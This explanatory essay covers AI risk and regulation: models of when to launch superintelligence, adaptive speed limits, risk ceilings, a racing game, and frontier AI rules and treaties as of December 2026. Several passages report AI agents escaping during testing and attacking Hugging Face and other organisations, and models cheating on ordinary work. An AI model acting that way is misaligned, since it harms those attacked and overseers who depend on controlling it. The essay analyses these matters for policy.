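The main thing missing from this simple model is a reason to wait. In the model, all the growth and risk arrive at once, so nobody can postpone using AI until research has made it safer. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a forum post extending Jones's work, considered pauses. After its author corrected an error in the code in August 2025, the results favoured a pause in some cases where they previously had not.

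### Counting only people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes the argument about longer lives much further. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, in this case the ageing and ordinary disease that will kill everyone now alive if nothing changes. He counts only the interests of people who already exist (a person-affecting view).

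On this view, even very high risks can look acceptable. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, but would have 1,400 if superintelligence went well. Launching it would increase their expected years of life as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below about 97 percent (1 − 40/1,400).

That sum compares launching now with never launching. A choice about timing must also include what people gain by waiting. Suppose the risk today is 20 percent, and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. About 0.8 percent of the world's people die each year, and those who die before the launch miss the benefits. If developers launch now, 80 percent of people alive today can expect to benefit. If they wait a year, the risk falls to 18 percent and the share who benefit rises to 81.3 percent (0.992 × 0.82), so waiting is better. The gain from each further year shrinks,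 and the best time to launch is after about ten years, when the risk is about 7 percent.

If research removed only 2 percent of the remaining risk each year, waiting a year would lower the share to 79.8 percent. In that case, developers should launch immediately and accept the 20 percent risk. These figures are invented, but they illustrate the uncomfortable result that there is less reason to wait when safety research achieves less.

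Bostrom's models include safety progress, the quality of people's lives and a preference for benefits that come sooner. Giving extra weight to people who are badly off makes the best launch date earlier. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), the best strategy under many of the models' settings is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. This differs from the usual proposal for a pause, which is to stop before anyone has built the dangerous system.

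Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, finds it striking that Bostrom considers only people alive today. He notes that Bostrom's advice in some cases is to launch at once even at a 95 percent risk of doom. This person-affecting calculation gives no weight to the future generations that extinction would prevent from existing. Someone who cares about those generations could accept a much longer delay, since a few decades are short compared with the future at stake.

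The calculation has another problem, even for people who accept the person-affecting view. It treats a 97 percent chance of killing everyone the same as a plan to kill 97 percent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the plan monstrous, so they must care about more than expected years of life.

Bostrom presents his conclusion as provisional. In a note at the start of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he writes that he left out the perspective of minimising existential risk, and that other factors would affect which timeline is best overall. His disagreement with Häggström is therefore mainly about whose interests should count, which testing cannot settle.

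Damon Binder's earlier *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) reached a milder conclusion, that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity. Binder added that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take larger risks. Better safety techniques might not always reduce the danger, because such people could respond by launching sooner.

### An adaptive speed limit

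In the models so far, someone chooses the best pace for everyone. In practice a company sets the pace, and it may know more than the regulator and care less about the harm. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies what a regulator should do in that case.

In their model, a technology is either good or bad for society. A company decides in each period how far to develop or deploy it, and can never reverse what it has done. Both sides learn by doing, as the technology grows, and by waiting, as time passes. Expanding the technology risks an irreversible mistake, while waiting postpones the benefits. Some lessons require both. For example, a drug's side effect might appear only after several years of wide use.

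The company is keener on risk than society is. It might ignore part of the harm if the technology is bad, or take an unusually large share of the gains if it is good. The regulator could respond with taxes, fixed limits or some combination. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, which works as follows:

1. The regulator works out how far it would take the technology now if it controlled the company, given the evidence so far.
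2. It makes that level the maximum and lets the company choose any level up to it without a tax.
3. In the next period it looks at the new evidence and decides how far to raise the maximum. If the evidence is bad, the maximum stays where it is.

Their first theorem is that no other policy gives society a better result in the worst case, whatever the company secretly knows and however strongly it favours risk. If the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, the regulator can do no better than follow its own plan, and the limit holds the company to that plan. If the company knows more, it might stay below the limit, for example because an internal test went badly. But society would also have wanted to stop if it had seen evidence bad enough to stop a company that likes risk. The company's private knowledge can therefore only improve the result.

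The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will stick to its policy. A policy is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where another policy would serve society at least as well in every case and better in some. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy with the best worst case, provided the technology has a finite number of possible levels. Time consistency is useful because companies may ignore a rule they expect the regulator to abandon.

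Neither theorem proves that AI should develop more slowly than it does now. If the regulator is confident that a technology is safe, the limit could be so high that the company never reaches it. A policy with the best worst case may also do worse than others on average. And a company may be more cautious than society, perhaps because it fears lawsuits. The proof does not cover that case, because an upper limit cannot make the company go faster.

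The regulator also has to know what level the technology has reached and be able to stop the company from exceeding the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. In June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they wrote that the 2023 call for a pause was premature in hindsight because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. Unlike a fixed schedule, an adaptive limit could have taken the attack into account.

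Amodei proposes that a company wait before using a new model to build the next one. The wait would be a speed limit of this kind only if the agency adjusted its length as evidence came in. The theorems support adjusting it, but give no reason to start at 60 days rather than 600.

### Can a regulator limit both risk and delay?

Waiting also gives researchers time to make the technology safer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) asks how well safety research has to work for a regulator to promise both that the risk of catastrophe in any month will not exceed a ceiling and that each new level of capability will arrive by a deadline. The deadline is meant to keep a rival from taking the lead.

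Gan takes most of his main figures from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. The scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, the scenario lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of control over AI. A rival would need about 12 months to catch up.

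Gan measures danger as a hazard, the rate at which catastrophe would occur. A constant hazard of H for one month gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H) for that month. The ceiling is 0.0492, or about 4.8 percent a month for three companies together. The rest is arithmetic:

1. Without any safety research, simply operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling.
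2. Safety research must therefore halve the hazard about 5.8 times, since 2^5.8 is roughly 57.
3. If the company put all its computing power into safety research, and research worked as well as the scenario assumes, each halving would take about 2.9 months. With unrounded figures, the total is 17.2 months.
4. The deadline allows 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay.
5. Dividing 17.2 by 30 gives 0.57. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed, nobody can keep both promises.

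Even 0.57 may not be enough, because the calculation leaves no computing power for building the final model. Gan therefore looks for a plan that would work. In this plan, the company does only safety research for the first 12 months, then follows the original 18-month path.

The plan works because the company's computing power doubles every six months in the scenario. After a year the company has four times as much, so research that would have taken half of its computing power now takes an eighth, leaving the rest for safety. Under this plan, the company can keep both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. Between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody knows whether any plan would work.

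At 0.69, the plan leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the original scenario. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, including everything they would have received in the first two years, since they get nothing until month 30. The five-year figure is low because services are much more valuable once the final model exists.

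If a regulator could rule out safety research being less productive than assumed, it could choose a plan that sacrifices less service. This plan would start with 7.5 months of safety research and then provide some service to customers. It would lose 4.1 percent of five-year services and also leave an 8 percent risk. Better evidence about safety research would therefore be valuable, because it would let a regulator promise the same ceiling on risk with less delay.

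Gan's cost figures leave out the services that people would lose in a catastrophe. Including them would make full speed look much worse. Full speed's 25 percent chance of full services is worth roughly 25 percent of their value, while a 92 percent chance of 87 percent of the services is worth roughly 80 percent.

### The figures are judgements

Nobody has measured the main quantities in this scenario. Gan set the productivity of safety research by working backwards from another of the AI Futures Project's judgements, that a system of government risk limits would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. He treated that system as a 12-month pause and calculated that, to produce the same fall, a month of research at the company's usual level would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. If the AI Futures Project is wrong about the 40 percent, this figure is wrong too.

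Other estimates of the overall risk are far lower. Gan cites a forecasting group that put the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. He reran the scenario with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent, lowering the ceiling in proportion to the risk, and the thresholds of 0.57 and 0.69 did not change. Lowering the ceiling makes this result less reassuring, because a regulator that kept the original ceiling would find it much easier to meet.

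If development at full speed takes 36 months instead of 18, the thresholds fall to 0.50 and 0.59, but customers lose 43 percent of five-year services instead of 13 percent.

The plan also assumes that lessons from today's models still apply to much stronger ones. If half of that knowledge becomes useless as models get stronger, the plan fails unless research is at least 7% more productive than assumed. Amodei raises the same concern about studying weak systems by comparing old models to bacteria.

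The best time to pause depends on how well knowledge keeps its value and how much easier research becomes with stronger models. If knowledge keeps its value and research does not get easier, a 12-month pause is best at the very start, where it cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. If half the knowledge is lost and the strongest models make research three times as productive, the best time to begin is after 9.2 months, which leaves a 27 percent risk, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. Waiting for better models to study therefore gains little in this scenario, even under assumptions that favour it. A late pause also cannot undo an earlier breach of the ceiling.

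### If safety research achieves little

Slowing down can increase the risk. Gan separates the risk of operating a model, which accumulates for as long as it is in use, from the risk of building a stronger one, which depends on how large the advance is. A slower company makes the same advances but operates each dangerous model for longer, so if safety research achieves nothing, delay only adds to the operating risk.

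In the scenario, limiting capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power delays the final model by 12 months. If safety research is useless, this raises the risk of catastrophe from 75 to about 80 percent. A 12-month pause at the start instead lowers the risk by nearly 5 points, because the first model is relatively safe and the company later has enough computing power to get through the dangerous stages faster. But this assumes that a sudden advance is no more dangerous than a gradual one of the same size. If it is more dangerous, the pause could raise the risk.

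A ceiling on risk can also require much more delay than its supporters expect. If safety research is half as productive as assumed and the full-speed risk is still 75 percent, Gan's ceiling delays development by 25 months and ends with a risk of about 82 percent. If the weaker research raises the full-speed risk to 94 percent, the ceiling lowers it to 88 percent but delays development by 33 months. In both cases, the rival would have overtaken the company long before the delay ended.

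A low monthly ceiling on risk does not guarantee a low total risk. A company that stayed exactly at Gan's ceiling for 30 months would have a 77 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Gan's plan has a much lower total risk because its monthly risk is far below the ceiling for most of that time. A regulator that wanted to limit the total risk would do better to set a limit for the whole period.

If safety research is unproductive, different goals therefore call for opposite decisions about when to launch. Someone who wants to save as many people alive today as possible should launch sooner, because waiting gains little. Someone who has promised to stay below a fixed level of risk must wait longer, perhaps for decades. Scher and colleagues propose a halt that could last that long, while Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. Much of their disagreement is over how productive safety research is.

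Researchers can measure parts of this. In Gray Swan's test, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated about 70 percent less often than Opus 5, or nearly two halvings. But cheating on ordinary work differs from escaping human control. Researchers could estimate the number Gan needs by developing a safety method on one generation of models, applying it unchanged to the next two, and recording how much of the improvement remains.

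## Can precaution bind competing companies and states?

Gan's plan needs a deadline because a rival may overtake a company that waits too long. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause. A simple game shows how competition can prevent restraint even when everyone would be better off with it.

### A game with two developers

Two developers each choose whether to pace their work or race. The invented scores show how well each does, with the first developer's score first:

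| | Second developer paces | Second developer races |
|---|---|---|
| First developer paces | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| First developer races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the second developer paces, the first gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If the second races, the first gets 1 by pacing and 2 by racing. The second developer faces the same payoffs, so each does one point better by racing, whatever the other does. In this prisoner's dilemma, both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both paced.

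Suppose a regulator takes 2 points from any developer who races. Racing then yields 2 instead of 4 against a developer who paces, and 0 instead of 2 against one who races, so pacing is better in both cases.

The penalty works only if the regulator can tell who is racing. If it catches half of all racers, the expected penalty is 1 point, which only cancels the gain from racing. If it catches one in ten, the penalty has to exceed 10 points, more than twice the most a racer can win. Few companies could pay a fine that large, so a regulator cannot make up for rare detection with harsher punishment.

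The game leaves out that developers compete again with every generation of models. If each promises to pace for as long as the other does, a developer that races gains one point in that round but loses one in every later round, so pacing can be the better choice even without a regulator. But the other developer has to notice the racing, and the promise won't deter it if one round could decide the whole contest.

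The game also leaves out the danger of racing. A developer would pace even without a penalty for racing if it expected the added risk of catastrophe from its own racing to lower its payoff by more than one point. But companies may consider the risk small, or worth taking because others would bear most of it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

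Real races also have more than two competitors. If the regulator cannot penalise a third developer, penalising the first two may put the third ahead.

### The rules in December 2026

The main rules for frontier models differ in what triggers them, what they require before anyone has shown harm, and who can stop a model:

| Rule | Trigger | Required before harm | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
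| EU AI Act | A general-purpose model on the EU market, with extra duties above 10^25 training operations | Documentation, and above the threshold also testing, risk reduction and security | European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for companies with revenue above $500 million | A published safety framework and a report on each new model | Nobody, under this law |
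| White House Accord | Signing it | Internal controls and outside audits | The company |
| China's 2023 measures | A public generative AI service that could influence opinion | A security assessment and registration of the algorithm | Internet regulator |
| United Kingdom | No law specific to frontier models | Voluntary testing | The company |

The EU and California both use the amount of computation in training as a trigger because a developer can calculate it before training, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is just above the European threshold but less than an eighth of California's.

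In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) consider such thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and advise officials to be ready to replace the measure itself as well as the number. One reason is that algorithms are improving. At the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over two years, which is an argument for lowering the thresholds. The falling price of computing is an argument for raising them, because more and more companies will exceed them with models far behind the frontier.

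European law allows for some of these errors. Under *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, the Commission can impose the extra duties on a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it must amend the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary. A company can also try to show that a model above the threshold is not dangerous enough to need the extra duties, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) from Technology's Legal Edge.

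### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The extra duties concern systemic risk. As defined in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, this covers significant effects on the EU market that come from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The definition is close to one of harm to societal welfare, but it applies only to risks specific to the most capable models.

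Before anything goes wrong, a company must test its model for these risks, including by attacking it as a criminal might, and assess and reduce those it finds. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) also lists adequate cybersecurity as a duty. Unlike Article 14's rules on human oversight, these duties already apply.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a company and, if they are not enough, examine the model itself. *Article 92* lets it appoint independent experts and request access to the source code. *Article 93* lets it ask the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the company offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case.

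The first test of these powers may come soon. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open in December or January. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude had attacked three other organisations during tests. The Commission asked both companies for information in October and said it was still assessing their replies.

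Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these attacks. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market, and both companies' agents escaped during testing. But Article 55, as given in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires companies to assess risks that may stem from a model's development. The Commission could therefore argue that a company failed to assess the risks of its own research. If that argument fails, the strongest of these laws will not cover the stage at which the worst known incidents happened.

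The fine can reach 3 percent of a company's yearly sales. It deters racing only if the company would gain less than that by racing, and a lead in AI may be worth far more. Losing access to the European market would hurt much more than the fine. But withdrawing a model from the market works only while the company controls it, so withdrawal would come too late for an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

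### "Trust but verify" in California

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked for expert advice, which led to the report by Bommasani and colleagues. They recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose how they manage risks and outsiders check the disclosures.

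SB 53, which became law in 2025, follows much of this advice. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, but they decide themselves which safeguards are good enough. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

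California's law covers unreleased models. Large developers must regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. State officials might therefore learn about a dangerous prototype that European law arguably exempts, but they could not order the company to stop using it.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, presents California's SB 53 as a way to ease the evidence dilemma. The state collects evidence that later laws can use, instead of fixing detailed safeguards now. The researchers call SB 53 a first step and want California to develop better evaluation, make sure it hears about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

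New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

These laws do more to improve verification than to deter racing. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company subject to its fuller duties. That is enough to discourage a company from hiding an incident if discovery would also embarrass it, but not to persuade it to give up months of progress. Disclosure could still make stronger rules possible, because a legislature that knows which safeguards companies use can require the best safeguards.

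### The White House Accord and the bills in Congress

The federal government relies mainly on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor checks them again, and an independent committee of the board makes sure problems get fixed.

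The accord had no dates at first. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists those that the companies have since accepted:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the board committee |

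Companies will hire auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor might start by checking a company against standards that the company is still writing.

The accord applies during training as well as after release, so it covers the stage that European law may miss. It also addresses the risk that executives will dismiss internal safety warnings. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives did so months before its models began hacking outside systems. Such warnings would be harder to ignore if a board committee received them directly. But the committee answers to the company's shareholders, who may lose money if a competitor releases first.

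President Trump called the accord "morally binding", which in the game means that the penalty for breaking it is embarrassment. Its supporters disagree about whether it is enough. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". The text does not rule out later laws.

The government also assesses models itself, partly in secret. AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* summarises a 2026 executive order that provides for classified benchmarks. In September a coalition asked the administration to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that Congress needs the framework to write good laws. Secrecy may be necessary for tests that involve weapons, but a classified result cannot reassure a competitor or another country that a company is pacing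 its development.

Congress could replace voluntary promises with a law. On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

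Requiring a catastrophe to be imminent would make the power to block a model nearly useless as precaution. Even if a test suggested that a model might help someone make a pathogen, officials would have to show that the danger was imminent. Amodei's five principles, published a month later, go considerably further by allowing an agency to block a model for inadequate safeguards.

Another proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, would treat models more like nuclear material. Government agencies would define hazard levels within six months and the safeguards for each. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies with full access to their models and facilities, which would avoid the problem of companies paying their own auditors. The framework does not specify when the examiners could block a model. Companies whose AI is used in high-risk military and intelligence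 work could be liable for harm if they knowingly hid serious risks.

### Britain and China

Britain has one of the world's leading testing bodies but no law that gives it power over frontier models. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by a committee of the House of Commons, identified ten gaps:

1. The government has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
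2. It has no legal right of access to models.
3. Nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims.
4. Controls on training, containment and internal use are too weak.
5. Companies need not provide evidence of safety before release.
6. They need not report incidents.
7. The government cannot restrict or halt a model's deployment.
8. Safeguards are too weak for releases that nobody can reverse, such as those of open-weight models.
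9. Victims have inadequate ways to hold companies liable and obtain redress.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

The UK AI Security Institute depends on companies' cooperation, so it could not delay a model's release if it found a dangerous ability and the company disagreed. The committee wants a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, along with targeted regulation, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and international cooperation. It notes that most developers of the most advanced models are headquartered in the United States or China. Britain can set conditions for its own market, but it has little control over how a Californian company trains a model.

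This helps to explain why the government is looking abroad first. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated these principles should come before a dedicated British law. The committee's gaps could then stay open as long as the negotiations last. Britain would also be asking other countries to accept independent checks that it doesn't yet require at home.

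China already regulates AI more than people might expect from the talk of a race. Its 2023 measures require companies to pass a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. But the assessments mostly cover political and other prohibited content, and a company can train a model for its own research without one. On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*.

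In the same month, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that frontier models show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The essay weakens the assumption that Chinese leaders dismiss the danger. But publishing it does not slow any Chinese company down, so it is weak evidence that China would restrain them. Safety standards that applied during training would be better evidence.

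### Does restraint hand the lead to rivals?

Critics of national regulation argue that a country that slows its own companies gives the lead to countries that do not. This argument applies much better to limits on training than to rules on sales. A Chinese company that sells access to its model in Europe has the same duties under the AI Act as a French one, so the Act does not favour the Chinese company there. But a limit on training, such as Amodei's waiting period or a national moratorium, binds only the companies that train where it applies.

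How much would be lost under such a limit depends on the size of the American lead. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored within one point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents, and Kapoor and Narayanan put open-weight models only months behind the best closed ones. The American lead may be larger than these comparisons suggest, because the leading companies also have unreleased models, but it may matter less in areas such as routine fraud, where a few months make little practical difference.

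A lead of several months would probably be enough for a 60-day waiting period, if the total delay is the four months Gould and Bostock estimate. But it would not cover the year or two Amodei wants, let alone a halt lasting decades. These longer delays require a much larger lead or a rival that also slows down.

The United States is using chip controls to try to create a larger lead. Chinese companies got around earlier controls by renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. Since 19 November 2026, data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies have needed a licence for advanced chips, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Congress is considering stricter controls in its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun.

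Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. If that is right, the controls could give American companies more time for safety work. But nothing requires them to use the time that way, and they could use it to extend their lead instead.

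The penalty in the game gives developers a reason to pace because it applies only to those who race. The chip controls apply to Chinese companies whether they race or pace, so they slow China down without giving it that reason. They might also encourage China to build its own chips, which would later make an agreement harder to verify. The United States could give China a reason to pace by offering to relax the controls in return for inspections, but it would be giving up part of its lead and would need to be able to check that China kept its promise.

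The critics also overlook how the leader's pace affects its followers' pace. Followers learn from the leader's published research and can train their models on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. If the leader slows down, they have less to copy. The leader therefore loses less ground by holding back than it seems, but only until the followers catch up.

Open-weight models are the critics' strongest evidence, because rules on American companies don't prevent foreign releases. Once a foreign open-weight model is released, stopping American models of the same capability would add little protection. Delaying a more capable American model could still be worthwhile, because hospitals and software makers would have months to fix their weaknesses before a foreign equivalent appears.

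### Agreements that states could check

A government can penalise companies that race, but no higher authority can penalise the United States and China for racing. An agreement between them would have to rely on each side noticing when the other cheats and being able to respond.

President Ronald Reagan often quoted the Russian proverb "trust but verify" in arms talks with the Soviet Union. The two countries' 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows what verification can achieve. For 13 years, American inspectors at the gates of a Soviet missile factory and their counterparts in Utah checked vehicles large enough to hold a banned missile. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing it.

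Limits on frontier AI would be only partly verifiable. Large training runs need many thousands of chips, which only a few companies can make, in buildings that use as much electricity as a city. Satellite images can reveal the buildings but not whether the chips inside are training a banned model or answering customers' questions. The finished model is a file that fits on a few hard drives, and better algorithms could run on smaller, hidden clusters. Inspectors would therefore probably notice a huge new data centre but miss a research breakthrough.

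Such an agreement needs a level of assurance that Brundage and colleagues did not expect to be ready before late 2027. Even OpenAI took about a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, and it has far better access to its systems than any foreign inspector would. A treaty that depended on detecting every dangerous experiment could not be enforced today.

States could start with promises easier to check, such as declaring their large data centres and reporting serious incidents. The disclosure and independent checks in the proposed Manchester Compact could give inspectors experience, though its announced themes include no penalty for racing.

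The economist Thomas Schelling suggested in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that rivals who do not trust each other can divide a large bargain into small steps. If two countries agreed to delay their largest training runs for a year, the one that kept its word could fall a year behind a rival that cheated. If they agreed to two weeks at a time and inspected each other's largest data centres before each extension, a country caught cheating would gain only about two weeks. Inspectors would still miss some violations, so the length of each step should depend on how quickly they can detect one.
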